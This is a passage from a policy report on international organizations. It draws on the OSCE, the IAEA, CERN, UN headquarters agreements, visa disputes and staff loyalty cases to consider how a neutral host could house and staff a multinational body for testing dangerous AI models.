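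The content of the two budgets explains more. The first contained almost exactly the cut that the United States had demanded when it threatened to leave. The second held down spending on the institutions that Russia disliked. Another dispute had become easier to settle because Armenia and Azerbaijan jointly asked the OSCE in 2025 to close the Minsk Group, and the other states agreed. These changes would have helped a chair from any country.

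The cuts do not fully explain Russia's vote in March, since the United States, not Russia, had been asking for them. Vindobona's *OSCE Ends Five-Year Budget Deadlock Under Swiss Leadership* (2026) says observers took the vote as a sign that no one, including Russia, wanted to risk the end of the organization. This is plausible, because the OSCE is one of the few bodies where Russia still sits with the United States and the rest of Europe, and Moscow gave up very little by approving a small budget.

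Switzerland probably helped by listening to everyone and writing texts that each government could accept, much as the neutral states did in the 1970s, but it could not make governments willing to compromise. The failure at Lugano is perhaps the best evidence of this, because the chair was the same and only a week had passed. Governments that disagree about money can usually settle on a figure between their positions, but there was no middle position on whether to appoint Cyprus. Switzerland tried to create one by spreading the chairmanship over several years, but this did not work in time.

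### Nuclear inspectors at Zaporizhzhia

The IAEA, based in the same city, was able to act under different rules. Its 35-member Board of Governors takes most decisions by simple majority, though the budget needs two-thirds. Russia sits on the board but has no veto. On 3 March 2022 the board passed a resolution deploring the invasion and calling on Russia to stop all actions against Ukrainian nuclear sites. Twenty-six members voted for it, and only Russia and China voted against. The next day Russian forces seized the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, Europe's largest.

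The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, spent months negotiating access with both governments. On 1 September he led a team across the front line to the plant and left inspectors there, and the agency has kept a rotating team at the site since. In January 2023 it also placed staff at Ukraine's other nuclear plants and at Chernobyl. The teams report on shelling, power supplies and cooling systems. In October 2025 the agency arranged local ceasefires so repair crews could reconnect the Zaporizhzhia plant to the grid after a month on emergency diesel generators.

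Majority voting let the agency criticize Russia, plan this work and pay for it. But the board's votes could not get inspectors past a Russian checkpoint, and Russia has not left the plant despite the board's repeated calls to do so. Inspectors needed consent from both armies, which gave it because a reactor accident would harm both Russia and Ukraine. The Russians running the plant still delayed or refused some requests to see parts of it. In December 2024, a drone struck an agency car on the road to the site, but nobody was hurt.

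Russia has stayed in the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) throughout. It has its own reasons to stay, since it exports reactors and wants a say in nuclear rules. The other members have not used their power to suspend it. Iran, by contrast, suspended cooperation with the agency in July 2025, after Israel and the United States had bombed its nuclear sites, and accused the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, of bias. The agency's seat in neutral Austria had no visible effect on Iran's decision.

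### Two scientific institutes

CERN's main site is in Switzerland, and its underground machines extend into France. Each member state has one vote on CERN's council, which decides most questions by simple majority. Russia was never a member, but it had observer status and a cooperation agreement. Russian institutes also helped build the detectors at the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's main particle accelerator.

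In March 2022 CERN's council suspended Russia's observer status and stopped new collaborations. It later decided to let the cooperation agreement expire on 30 November 2024. About 500 researchers from Russian institutes lost access to the laboratory's work, while Russians employed by universities elsewhere could continue. Switzerland's neutrality did not prevent this, and perhaps could not have, because Switzerland had only one vote and most of the other member states belonged to NATO.

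The council treated the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research differently, choosing in 2024 not to end CERN's agreement with it. The institute is in Dubna, north of Moscow, and Russia pays most of its costs, but it is legally an international organization with several member states. Supporters of the decision wanted to keep one scientific link to the east. Ukraine objected strongly, and critics regarded the institute as effectively Russian. The decision shows how much can depend on legal form, since physicists in Dubna kept a connection to CERN that their colleagues at Russian national institutes lost.

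A shared AI laboratory in Geneva would carry a similar risk for Chinese scientists. If most of the members were American allies and the council voted by simple majority, the other members could exclude China during a crisis over Taiwan without Swiss approval. The founders could protect China's place by requiring unanimity for exclusion, without also giving every member a veto over the budget. The OSCE has both protections, and the budget veto has caused most of the damage.

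IIASA, the East-West research institute outside Vienna, had both the Russian and the Ukrainian academies of sciences among its members when the invasion began. The Russian academy seems to have kept its membership. As in the 1980s, the institute's members are non-governmental, so a state can break with Moscow without anyone leaving the council. The three-quarters voting rule of 1972 also made it harder for a bare majority to expel a rival, without giving any single member a veto. IIASA requires much less of its members than the other three bodies do. It sends no inspectors to Russia and needs no Russian signature on a ceasefire, so the other members can tolerate a Russian member with little difficulty.

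## What can a host state promise in law, and when does it refuse entry?

Austria controlled who could enter the country and whether the police could enter the OSCE's building, though it could not give the organization a budget or a chair. Hosts settle the rules on entry in a headquarters agreement. They have usually respected an organization's buildings and files, at least openly, but have been much less reliable about granting visas.

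### What a headquarters agreement contains

The United Nations and the United States signed the best-known of these treaties in June 1947, for the UN site in New York. The IAEA and Austria signed theirs in December 1957, and *The Texts of the Agency's Agreements with the Republic of Austria* (IAEA, 1959) contains the full text. Switzerland also has a general law, the Host State Act of 2007, which the United Nations (2008) reprinted in its legal yearbook. The Act sets out what the Swiss government may grant, and the government then makes an agreement with each organization.

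An organization needs legal personality before it can do ordinary business. Austria recognized the IAEA's capacity to make contracts, buy and sell property, and bring cases in court. Without this status, a testing body would have to ask a member state to lease a building and buy computers on its behalf.

Austrian officials may enter the IAEA's offices on duty only with the Director General's consent, and nobody may serve court papers or seize property there without it. Austrian law still applies inside, except where it conflicts with regulations that the agency needs for its work. In return, the agency must not shelter people who are avoiding arrest. Its archives are inviolable wherever they are. Austria repeated this promise in a much later draft agreement for an Interpol academy, published by the Austrian Parliament. The 1957 definition of archives includes records, films and sound recordings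 "belonging to or held by" the agency. Because "held" covers files that the organization keeps for somebody else, the wording would be valuable to an AI developer.

The IAEA is also immune from lawsuits unless it waives its immunity, and even then a court cannot seize its assets to enforce a judgment. This could leave an unpaid supplier with no remedy, so the agency must provide another way to settle such claims. The Swiss Act obliges the government to secure a similar commitment from each organization. A host can narrow immunity that rests only on its own statute. In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019), the US Supreme Court held that organizations relying on a 1945 American law have no more immunity than foreign governments, which people can sue over commercial activities. A testing body that charged developers for its services would therefore be safer with immunity under a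 treaty.

The IAEA pays no Austrian taxes, and goods for its official use may enter and leave the country free of customs duties and import or export restrictions. Its agreement with Austria mentions scientific and industrial equipment, so AI chips would probably qualify. But Austria can lift only its own restrictions, not another country's licence requirements for chips. It also has less freedom than in 1957, because European Union law now governs customs and the export of sensitive technology. EU treaties protect agreements that a member made before it joined, but a new Austrian agreement would have to comply with EU rules.

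Austria must let delegates, staff, visiting experts, accredited journalists and invited guests enter and leave the country and travel to the IAEA's offices. It must issue their visas free of charge and "as promptly as possible", a phrase the UN agreement also uses. Neither treaty gives a number of days. Austria cannot refuse people entry on the grounds of their official work for the agency, and its duties apply even if it has no diplomatic relations with their country. It must work out with the agency any security precautions that affect the agreement. Switzerland gives resident officials a card that serves as a residence permit and replaces a visa. Their organization must first ask the foreign ministry to let them take up their duties, and the Swiss rules set no deadline for an answer.

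Both treaties send unresolved disputes to three arbitrators. The organization and the host each name one, and those two arbitrators choose the third. If they cannot agree, the president of the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, appoints the third. Neither treaty provides for a host that refuses to name its arbitrator.

In Switzerland, an AI body's legal form would determine how many of these protections it received. If states created it by treaty, it could have all of them. Swiss law also has a "quasi-governmental" category for organizations whose members are mostly states, public bodies or institutions doing government work. These organizations can have inviolable archives and tax relief, but the rules do not list inviolable premises or immunity from lawsuits for them. A group of national AI safety institutes without a treaty might fall into this category. An international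 non-governmental organization gets no immunities, though the government may give it money. IIASA's non-governmental membership helped it survive the American withdrawal in 1982, but founders who copied that structure in Geneva would give up much of their legal protection.

Bodies can get around this if governments formally recognize them and they do work normally left to intergovernmental organizations. Gavi, the vaccine alliance, has vaccine manufacturers on its board and still received Swiss immunities in 2009. AI companies could likewise sit on the board of a testing body if enough governments endorsed it. The Swiss government may revoke immunities if it finds abuse, so the founders would want their agreement to have arbitrators first decide whether abuse occurred.

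### An organization without a treaty

The OSCE has no founding treaty. Its participating states regard the 1975 Helsinki Final Act as politically but not legally binding, and lawyers still disagree about whether the OSCE has legal personality under international law. In 1993 the states recommended that each of them grant it legal capacity and immunities through national law, but many never did.

Austria passed such a law that year and signed a headquarters agreement with the OSCE in 2017, so the Vienna offices have protections close to those of a UN agency. In other countries, the OSCE has whatever protections each government chooses to give. For its monitors in Ukraine, it relied on a 2014 agreement with the government in Kyiv, but Russian-backed courts did not respect the agreement and imprisoned three of its Ukrainian employees. In 2007, experts finished a draft convention that would have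 given the OSCE the same status everywhere. It stalled because Russia also wanted a founding charter, which the United States did not want.

The AI safety institutes' network also has no treaty, so it would face this problem if it opened an office. One host could give it a protected building, but the network would still have to negotiate separately with every country where its staff worked or it stored equipment.

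### The World Court and the PLO mission

In December 1987 Congress passed a law barring the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) from keeping an office in the United States. The PLO had run an observer mission to the UN in New York since 1974. President Reagan's secretary of state had said that closing the mission would violate the 1947 agreement, and the administration opposed the measure. But Congress had attached the ban to a larger foreign affairs bill, which Reagan signed.

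The International Court of Justice's *Applicability of the Obligation to Arbitrate under Section 21* (1988) recounts what the UN tried next. On 14 January 1988 the Secretary-General declared a dispute and invoked the arbitration clause. American officials refused to enter the procedure formally, arguing that no dispute could exist until the law took effect. They agreed only to informal talks on matters such as the tribunal's costs, location and languages. On 2 March the General Assembly asked the Court whether the United States had to arbitrate. Nine days later the US attorney general ordered the mission to close, regardless of what the headquarters agreement required.

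On 26 April the judges, including one American, found unanimously that the United States was obliged to arbitrate, according to the International Court of Justice's summary. The opinion was only advisory, and it did not settle whether closing the mission would break the agreement. The United States still did not name an arbitrator.

In June 1988 Edmund Palmieri, a federal judge in New York, saved the mission. He ruled that Congress had not clearly meant to override the treaty, so the new law did not apply to the mission. The government did not appeal. The UN therefore got more help from the host's own independent courts than from the arbitration clause. This favours hosts such as Switzerland and Austria, where the government cannot tell judges how to rule. A new AI body would have less recourse than the UN did, because only certain UN organs and agencies may ask the ICJ for an advisory opinion.

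### Arafat, Abbas and the American visa

Five months after Palmieri's ruling, PLO leader Yasser Arafat applied for a visa to address the General Assembly. Secretary of State George Shultz refused it on 26 November 1988, saying that Arafat condoned and supported terrorism. The Los Angeles Times' *1947 Accord Between U.S., U.N* (1988) printed the entry clauses of the headquarters agreement that week. The Assembly voted 154 to 2 to hold its debate on Palestine in Geneva, where Arafat spoke on 13 December. The next day he renounced terrorism in terms the United States accepted, and it opened talks with the PLO. The UN could move the debate quickly because it already had a large conference centre in Geneva.

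The disagreement behind the refusal dates from 1947, when Congress approved the headquarters agreement but added that nothing in it weakened the United States' right to protect its security. The UN never accepted this as an exception. In *Status of Headquarters* (1953), UN officials were willing to accept visas that confined some visitors to the headquarters and the surrounding area. But they would not recognize a right to keep people out on security grounds, because the United States could then use the same reason to cancel any other part of the agreement.

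The United States refused entry to senior Palestinians again in 2025 and 2026, including President Mahmoud Abbas. *Trump administration again denies visas for Palestinian delegation* (Lee, 2026) reports that the State Department's reasons included payments to the families of prisoners convicted of attacks on Israelis, and Palestinian legal action against Israel at the ICJ and the International Criminal Court. The United States was therefore using its control over entry to the UN partly to punish the Palestinians for legal action in international courts. However, *US extends visa sanctions on Palestinian Authority officials, PLO members* (Singh, 2026) reports that it kept a waiver for the staff of the Palestinian UN mission, who could still attend UN meetings.

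The General Assembly let Abbas speak by video in both years rather than go to Geneva again. The 2026 vote was 152 to 3 with four abstentions, according to Yeni Şafak's *Hamas: US visa ban violates UN agreements*. Video is an easy substitute for giving a speech in person, but it would be of little use to an engineer who had to check whether someone had tampered with a computer.

In the same month the United States gave visas to Iran's president and foreign minister, although the war with Iran had not ended. The Indian Express' *Can US deny visas to foreign officials attending UN General Assembly?* reports that the United States restricted their movements and banned them from buying certain American goods. The decision to admit the Iranians but refuse the Palestinians was probably political, since the 1947 agreement protects people the UN invites as well as members' delegates. Refusing the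 Palestinians may also have seemed less risky because Palestine is an observer, while Iran is a full UN member. A neutral host has less reason to use visas this way because it takes no side in most of its guests' disputes.

### Lavrov, Łódź and the European travel bans

The EU's sanctions on Russia prohibit hundreds of named people from entering any member state, including Austria. Member governments can admit them in two circumstances:

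- *Host obligations*: the ban does not override a country's duties under international law as host to an intergovernmental organization or a UN conference. The EU treats hosting the OSCE the same way. The government only has to inform the other members.
- *Political dialogue*: a government may make an exception for an intergovernmental meeting that serves the aims of the sanctions, including one hosted by the country that chairs the OSCE. The other members have two working days to object. If any does, the exception needs a qualified majority.

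Poland chose to keep Sergey Lavrov out of the OSCE's 2022 ministerial meeting in Łódź, though EU sanctions did not require it to. It pointed out that he was under sanctions, but these froze his assets without banning him from travelling, as European Commission officials explained in 2025. Malta, also an EU member, let him attend the 2024 meeting. His spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, was under a travel ban, and Malta withdrew her visa, reportedly because other EU governments had objected.

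Unlike Poland, Austria admitted Russian legislators when the OSCE's Parliamentary Assembly met in Vienna in February 2023, on the first anniversary of the invasion. It issued visas to 18 of them, including 15 under EU sanctions, although 81 legislators from 20 countries had asked it not to. The Austrian government answered that it had a legal duty as host, and the Ukrainian and Lithuanian delegations boycotted the meeting. Britain and Poland had both refused Russian members the year before, when the assembly met in Birmingham and Warsaw. This is good evidence for a permanent seat in a state that takes its host duties seriously, because countries that host a single meeting have less to lose by refusing someone. Even though Austria had admitted its legislators, Russia later suspended its participation in the assembly, as RBC-Ukraine's *Швейцарія гарантувала Лаврову "безперешкодний приїзд" до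 ОБСЄ* (2026) notes.

The Swiss government copies EU travel bans into its own sanctions rules, because they do not apply directly in Switzerland. The Swiss migration authority can make exceptions for people attending international meetings. No other government votes on these decisions. Switzerland belongs to the Schengen area, where most European countries share border rules, but it can issue a visa valid only on its own territory.

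A host state cannot control the route delegates take to reach it. Switzerland is landlocked and almost entirely surrounded by EU states, which have closed their airspace to Russian aircraft but may grant exceptions. Before the 2026 OSCE ministerial meeting in Lugano, the Russian official Vladislav Maslennikov said his country would attend if Switzerland secured unhindered passage for its aircraft. He argued that OSCE rules obliged the chair to secure it, according to Gazeta.ru's *В МИД России рассказали, при каких условиях Москва примет участие в СМИД ОБСЕ в Лугано* (2026). The Swiss foreign minister, Ignazio Cassis, promised to arrange visas, logistics and security. He noted that Valentina Matviyenko, who chairs the upper house of Russia's parliament, had visited without difficulty in July 2025, according to RIA Novosti's *Швейцария готова гарантировать визы для участия России в конференции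 ОБСЕ* (2026).

There is no sign that Switzerland or its neighbours caused Lavrov's absence. His deputy, Alexander Grushko, led the delegation, according to TASS's *OSCE Ministerial meeting to be held in Switzerland’s Lugano* (2026). Even when a host removes a government's excuse for staying away, the government may not want to attend.

### Clauses for an AI testing body

Suppose the United States, China and other countries create by treaty a body that tests dangerous AI models at a data centre in a neutral state. The body would need the usual headquarters agreement and some additions. The table gives the main clauses in plain words, with the closest precedent for each.

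| What the host would promise | Precedent |
|---|---|
| The body may sign contracts, own equipment and go to court in its own name. | Yes. The IAEA agreement has this clause. |
| No official may enter the data centre without consent, or seize or copy model weights, test questions, logs or encryption keys, including those the body holds for others. | Mostly. Premises and archives have this protection in Vienna. Luxembourg gave it to servers holding Estonian government data in 2017. |
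| Host courts and prosecutors may not order the body, its staff or its contractors to hand over data. | Mostly. The IAEA's property is immune whoever holds it, but the agreement does not mention orders to contractors. |
| Chips and test equipment enter and leave free of duties and host restrictions. Customs officers clear them within five working days and do not open sealed machines. | Partly. The IAEA has the exemptions, but no deadline and no such rule for equipment. |
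| The host decides on visas for American, Chinese and other engineers within ten working days. If it does not answer, they may enter. | Partly. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives states 30 days to reject inspectors, whom they otherwise accept, and 30 days to issue visas. |
| In a power shortage, the site has the same priority as essential government services. | Yes. Austria promised this to the IAEA. |
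| The body and the host agree on safeguards for dangerous tests. | Yes. The IAEA agreement requires this for hazardous facilities. |
| The body may move temporarily to a fallback site without giving up its seat. | Partly. The IAEA may move its headquarters temporarily, but has no designated site. |
| If the host does not name an arbitrator within 14 days, an outside official names one. | Partly. Commercial arbitration often works this way, but the UN and IAEA agreements do not. |

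Austria has also made separate agreements to cover a technical site and the period before the headquarters agreement was ready. The IAEA's laboratories at Seibersdorf, outside Vienna, have their own agreement, which the Board of Governors approved in 1982, according to the agency. Austria granted temporary immunities in July 1957, five months before it signed the headquarters agreement, according to the IAEA's *Agreement between the Government of Austria and the Preparatory Commission* (1957). An AI body would also need temporary immunities if its first computers arrived before its treaty took effect.

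The visa deadline matters because a slow consulate would delay engineers from only one of the two main members. Americans can visit Switzerland or Austria for up to 90 days without a visa, but most Chinese citizens need one, and Beijing might suspect that a delay was deliberate. Officials normally have 15 days to decide on a short-stay Schengen visa and can extend this to 45. Since 2024, Singapore has let ordinary Chinese passport holders enter for up to 30 days without a visa, which gives it an advantage for brief visits, but engineers who moved there to work would still need permission.

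The host's promise about court orders binds only its own courts, which leaves a large gap. Under the CLOUD Act, a 2018 American law, American courts can order American companies to hand over data they control, even when the servers are abroad. If the body rented computers from such a company, an American judge could demand its logs without anyone entering the building in Geneva. A Chinese supplier would pose a similar problem, because Chinese law requires Chinese companies to assist the state's intelligence work. The body should own its machines and keep its own encryption keys, and the founding treaty should oblige every member, not only the host, to respect the body's archives.

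The clause providing for a fallback site would cost the most. The General Assembly was able to move a debate to Geneva in two weeks because it needed only a hall and interpreters, but a testing body would need a second set of chips, already installed, and another headquarters agreement. It should also choose a country that is unlikely to refuse entry to the same people at the same time as the main host. Vienna would be a poor fallback for Geneva, since Austria and Switzerland are both in the Schengen area and Switzerland usually adopts the EU's sanctions. Singapore would be better in this respect because it sets its own visa and sanctions policies.

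## Can staff from rival states serve one organization loyally?

A headquarters agreement protects international officials from the host country's police and courts, but much less from their own governments, which may control their next job or even their salary. Since 1919 international organizations have asked staff to put national loyalties aside at work, and governments have often made this difficult. The United States and the Soviet Union both pressured their citizens on the UN's staff, and moving the UN's headquarters to a neutral country would have prevented only some of that pressure.

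### The rule against taking instructions

In *The International Civil Servant in Law and in Fact* (1961), Dag Hammarskjöld, the UN's second secretary-general, traced the idea of an independent staff to the League of Nations. The League's planners first expected nine national secretaries, each with assistants from his own country, to take turns serving its council. Eric Drummond, the British diplomat who became its secretary-general, hired one joint staff instead. League rules required them to act only in the League's interests and prohibited them from taking instructions from any government. Drummond also kept them out of political decisions. This made impartiality easier, because officials who only prepared papers and carried out decisions had few chances to favour anyone.

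Article 100 of the UN Charter kept the League's rule and added a duty for governments. Staff may not seek or receive instructions from any government or "any other authority external to the Organization", and member states promise not to try to influence them. The United States and the Soviet Union were among the four powers that proposed the article in 1945. Later that year one delegation suggested that the UN should need a government's approval to hire that government's citizens, so that governments would have confidence in the staff. Most states rejected this because a government could use its approval to pressure the secretary-general.

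### Khrushchev's objection and Hammarskjöld's reply

The Charter also lets the Security Council and the General Assembly give the secretary-general political tasks, which Drummond had avoided. In July 1960 the Council asked Hammarskjöld to provide military help to the government of newly independent Congo. In September the country's president and its prime minister, Patrice Lumumba, each declared the other dismissed. The senior UN official there, an American, Andrew Cordier, closed the airports and the main radio station to prevent fighting. The closures mostly hurt Lumumba, whom Moscow supported.

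Later that month Nikita Khrushchev proposed replacing the secretary-general with three people, one each from the Western, communist and neutral countries. He argued that any single secretary-general would do what Washington wanted, since the Americans would never accept one who favoured the socialist states. According to the American columnist Walter Lippmann, he said that "while there are neutral countries, there are no neutral men". The three would have had to agree on everything, which would have given Moscow a veto at every step, as Time's *The Three Horses* pointed out. An AI testing body with American, Chinese and neutral co-directors would have the same weakness, because any of them could stop the release of an embarrassing result.

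Hammarskjöld replied in a lecture at Oxford in May 1961. He accepted that international officials have their own sympathies and ideals. The Charter requires them to know their biases and keep them out of their actions, as judges must. At a press conference two weeks later, he said that there was no neutral man but could be "neutral action by the right kind of man". He also answered critics who thought an impartial official should avoid controversial decisions. When governments adopt a vague instruction and then disagree about its meaning, he argued, somebody still has to act, and doing nothing may also help one side.

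This answers the claim that impartial service is impossible, but it gives a suspicious government no way to recognize such service. Hammarskjöld suggested that an official could follow the Charter and earlier decisions, report fully, and consult a committee of governments with different views, as he did over Congo. These steps leave less to personal judgment and let outsiders see how an official reached a decision. For an AI test, the members could agree beforehand on the questions, the scoring and the result that counts as dangerous, leaving evaluators few judgments to make.

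Hammarskjöld died in a plane crash that September. The Soviet Union then offered to accept a single temporary head with three deputies, none of whom would have a veto, according to *Soviet ‘Troika’ Plan Dropped*, a newspaper report from October 1961. The powers kept a single head but still cared a great deal about his nationality, and the job went to U Thant of Burma, a non-aligned country.

### American loyalty investigations

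In 1952 a US Senate subcommittee and a federal grand jury began looking for communists among the Americans on the UN's staff. Several refused to answer questions, citing their constitutional right not to incriminate themselves, and Secretary-General Trygve Lie dismissed them. Hammarskjöld later said that the charges concerned few people and rested mostly on inference.

The UN's Administrative Tribunal, which hears employment disputes, ruled in favor of eleven of the dismissed staff in 1953 and awarded them a total of about $180,000. Congress objected to paying. The General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether it could refuse to pay, and in July 1954 the Court ruled by nine votes to three that it could not.

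A headquarters in a neutral country would have given American staff some protection, because a Senate subcommittee cannot compel a witness in Geneva to appear. But in January 1953 President Truman ordered loyalty checks on American citizens in international organizations wherever they worked. UNESCO, the UN educational agency, was based in Paris, and it let several Americans go after they refused to cooperate. They also won their cases. The United States did accept that the secretary-general should make the final decision after seeing the evidence. The checks continued until a federal court ruled them unconstitutional in 1986.

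### Soviet secondment

Moscow had less need to investigate its citizens at the UN because it usually chose them, lent them to the UN for a few years and then took them back, an arrangement called secondment. According to *The Many Ways the U.N. Serves the USSR*, a report by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, all Soviet employees of the UN Secretariat were on secondment.

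American intelligence agencies described the system in the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Soviet Presence in the U.N. Secretariat* (1985). They counted 773 Soviet citizens at the UN and its agencies in 1984. At least 201 of these worked for agencies based in Austria or Switzerland, so a neutral seat was no obstacle. The report estimated that a quarter of the Soviets in the Secretariat were intelligence officers. This figure comes from the Soviet Union's main adversary, but the account of how Moscow controlled their pay is specific:

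1. Each employee handed the whole UN salary to a finance clerk at the Soviet mission.
2. The clerk paid back what a diplomat of the same rank earned, plus 10 percent and sometimes a housing allowance.
3. The Soviet government kept the rest, about $20 million a year.

The practice reportedly began in neutral Vienna in the early 1960s, when the Soviet ambassador complained that young graduates in international jobs earned three times his salary and were buying Western cars.

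Vladimir Yakimetz tried to leave this system. He joined the UN in 1977 as a reviser of Russian translations and later moved to a planning office. On 8 February 1983 his department head said he wanted to extend Yakimetz's contract. The next day Yakimetz applied for asylum in the United States, and he then resigned from his Soviet government posts. The UN let his contract expire that December. A senior UN official told The New York Times that an extension had required Soviet consent, which the Soviets had refused. The UN's lawyers later maintained that the secretary-general had been free to offer Yakimetz a permanent job and had given him reasonable consideration.

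The Administrative Tribunal rejected his appeal. According to the International Court of Justice's *Application for Review of Judgment No. 333*, the UN's stated reason for ending his employment was that a government had lent him and the loan was over. In May 1987 the Court let the tribunal's decision stand. It split 11 to 3 on whether the tribunal had misread the Charter, according to the United Nations' *Decisions and advisory opinions of international tribunals* (1987). The American, British and Norwegian judges dissented. The majority took a narrow view of the Court's task and did not retry the facts. The ruling therefore left seconded staff in a weak position, because if a government withdrew its support for someone, the UN could drop that person without having to show in detail how it had considered the case.

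Arkady Shevchenko, who became a UN under-secretary-general in 1973 and was the most senior Soviet official in the organization, secretly passed information to the CIA for more than two years before he defected in 1978. The New York Times' *Spying at the U.N* (1985) reported that he wrote in his memoir that every Soviet citizen who took the UN oath had to commit perjury. He broke that oath himself by spying for the United States, so the Soviet controls on staff had not guaranteed loyalty even to Moscow.

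### Removing or punishing officials

Governments can also pressure the people who run an organization. José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, was the first head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. In May 2000 the member states renewed his appointment by acclamation for a term ending in 2005. In early 2002 the United States asked him to resign, accusing him of mismanaging finances and damaging staff morale. Bustani said the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the chemical weapons treaty, which would have sent OPCW inspectors there while the United States was considering an invasion.

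A no-confidence motion against Bustani in the executive council received 17 votes in favor and 5 against, with 18 abstentions, and fell short of the required two-thirds of all members. The United States then called a special session of all the member states, which dismissed him on 22 April by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. Bustani alleged that the United States had threatened to withhold its contributions if he stayed.

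The International Labour Organization's Administrative Tribunal, which hears OPCW staff cases, ruled for him in 2003. Its *Judgment No. 2232* called the stated reasons for dismissing him extremely vague and found that he had received no fair procedure. The tribunal reasoned that officials would be vulnerable to every political change if members could remove a director whenever they wished. It awarded him his lost salary to 2005 and €50,000 in damages. He had not asked for his job back, which someone else had held for almost a year. An AI testing body would need an independent hearing before a dismissal, because a judgment a year later may compensate the director but does little for the organization.

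In 2025 the United States imposed personal sanctions on eight judges and three prosecutors of the International Criminal Court, mainly over investigations of Israelis and Americans. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge, said that he lost access to bank cards and to accounts with American companies, although he lives and works in Europe. In December 2025 a Moscow court convicted the Court's prosecutor, Karim Khan, and eight of its judges in their absence, after the Court had issued an arrest warrant for Vladimir Putin. By early 2026 the Houthi movement in Yemen had detained more than 70 UN employees, all Yemenis, and accused many of them of spying.

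Sanctions of this kind would seriously threaten AI evaluators. Many use American cloud services and software every day, and a Swiss bank that does business in dollars might close a sanctioned employee's account. The host could pay salaries through its central bank and provide software that does not depend on American companies. The founding treaty could also forbid members from sanctioning staff for official work, though a government determined to punish someone might break that promise, as governments have broken Article 100.

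### Does nationality change decisions?

For *Conflicts of Interest in International Organizations*, Mele, Anderfuhren-Biget and Varone surveyed about 1,400 employees of two UN humanitarian agencies in 2011 and 2012. They asked how often staff faced conflicts between the interests of their native country and those of the organization, on a five-point scale from never to always. Senior staff reported less conflict than junior staff, although the researchers had expected more because senior posts attract more political attention. Interviews with 17 of the respondents suggested that long service among colleagues from many countries weakens national identity, and that the local hiring of junior staff also helps explain the difference. These findings support a career service, but they rely on staff to report their own conflicts, and people are poor judges of their own bias. Only 34 percent of staff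 replied at one agency and 14 percent at the other.

Staff members' decisions are better evidence of their loyalty than their opinions are. In *Divided loyalties?*, Heinzel (2021) examined more than 50,000 procurement contracts in about 1,700 World Bank projects, and the nationalities of the 864 staff who supervised them. Local companies were more likely to win contracts when the supervisor came from the country where the project took place. This could be favouritism, but these supervisors also seemed to allow fewer restricted tenders, which keep competitors out and can be a sign of corruption. Heinzel concludes that they used their local knowledge to serve the Bank's aims.

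The study shows that nationality can affect decisions without any breach of duty, but it is less reassuring about staff from rival states. The World Bank wanted local companies to win more contracts, so a supervisor could please both the Bank and the home government. A Chinese evaluator who found that a Chinese model could design a pathogen could not please both the employer and Beijing if Beijing wanted a clean result.

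Judges at the International Court of Justice come closer to that situation, and their votes test Hammarskjöld's comparison between officials and judges. Eric Posner and Miguel de Figueiredo reported in 2005 that when a judge's own country was a party to a case, the judge voted for it about 90 percent of the time. Both sides usually have a judge of their own nationality, because a country without one may appoint one for the case. The law can't favour both sides, so it can't explain a figure that high. These judges owe their posts partly to governments, which makes them more like seconded staff than career officials.

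### What would pull AI evaluators in two directions?

An American who tests whether an AI model can help build a nuclear weapon may need a security clearance to see the relevant secrets. The US government can suspend a clearance, and holders must report some of their contacts with foreigners. An evaluator could therefore have to tell the US government about a Chinese colleague even though the testing body expects its employees to keep information about its staff confidential. The body could avoid this conflict by using only unclassified questions, but its tests for nuclear weapons risks would be less realistic.

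Chinese evaluators would have a different difficulty, because the National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires individual citizens to assist the state's intelligence work, the same duty that would make a Chinese supplier risky. Lawyers disagree about how far this duty extends to citizens abroad, but Americans would probably assume that it covers them. Beijing could promise in the founding treaty not to use the law against the body's staff, much as Article 100 of the UN Charter forbids governments to influence UN officials. Other members would find it hard to tell whether China was keeping the promise, especially if an evaluator's parents or children still lived there.

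Companies could have as much influence as governments. Many of the people best able to test advanced models work for the companies that build them, and the body would be tempted to borrow them. Article 100 of the UN Charter bars staff from taking instructions from governments or "any other authority", which would include a company. But an engineer on leave from OpenAI or Alibaba might still own shares that would lose value after a bad result, and would expect to go back. In 1945 the commission that prepared the UN's staff rules warned, with governments in mind, that officials on short-term loan could not fully put aside the interests of employers on whom they were "dependent ... for their future".

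The body could require evaluators to sell their shares and to wait two years before joining any developer whose models they had tested. Many good candidates would refuse, because AI companies pay far more than international organizations and two years is a long time to be away from current models. The body could pay them during the waiting period, but this would be expensive. A weaker rule would let evaluators return to their company but bar them from testing its models or those of its close competitors.

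### Career staff, mixed pairs or parallel teams

Hammarskjöld preferred career staff, with no more than about a third of the Secretariat on short loans. Permanent contracts make evaluators less dependent on a government or company for their next job, and the survey of UN staff suggests that long service helps loyalty. But AI methods change within months, and an evaluator who has spent ten years outside the leading laboratories may miss what a new model can do. Permanent contracts also cannot protect evaluators' relatives at home.

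In mixed pairs, an American and a Chinese evaluator would run each test together and both sign the result. Neither could easily change the questions or hide an answer without the other noticing. Brazil and Argentina have used a related method at their nuclear sites since 1991, with inspectors from each country checking the other's facilities on behalf of a joint agency. Pairs need twice as many people, and a partner who refuses to sign can block a result, much as any of the three leaders Khrushchev proposed for the UN could have blocked a decision. If a pair disagreed, the body could publish both opinions. Pairs are much better at preventing tampering than at stopping theft by insiders.

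Parallel national teams do not require anyone to be neutral. Each government sends its own specialists, who test the same model separately and compare results. The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar in 1988, when scientists from each country took their own instruments to the other's test site to measure a nuclear explosion. The teams can be open about whom they work for, and a large difference between their results shows that something is wrong. But this arrangement doubles the expense and lets the rival's employees study the model's behaviour directly, which its owner may refuse to allow. And if the Chinese team exaggerated the danger of an American model while the American team played it down, nobody would be there to decide who was right.

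A small career staff could deal with some of these disagreements by keeping the records and repeating disputed tests. It would need people from several countries outside the rivalry, and both governments would have to approve each of them, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with U Thant.

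## How does a protecting power carry business between enemies?

After two rival governments close their embassies, a protecting power can look after their citizens and carry messages between them. This has worked in many bitter disputes, but all three states must agree. In 2022, Russia refused to let Switzerland act for Ukraine. The Swiss mandate for the United States in Iran remained in force through the 2026 war, although Swiss diplomats had to leave Tehran for six weeks and other countries did the mediating.

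### From broken relations to a working mandate

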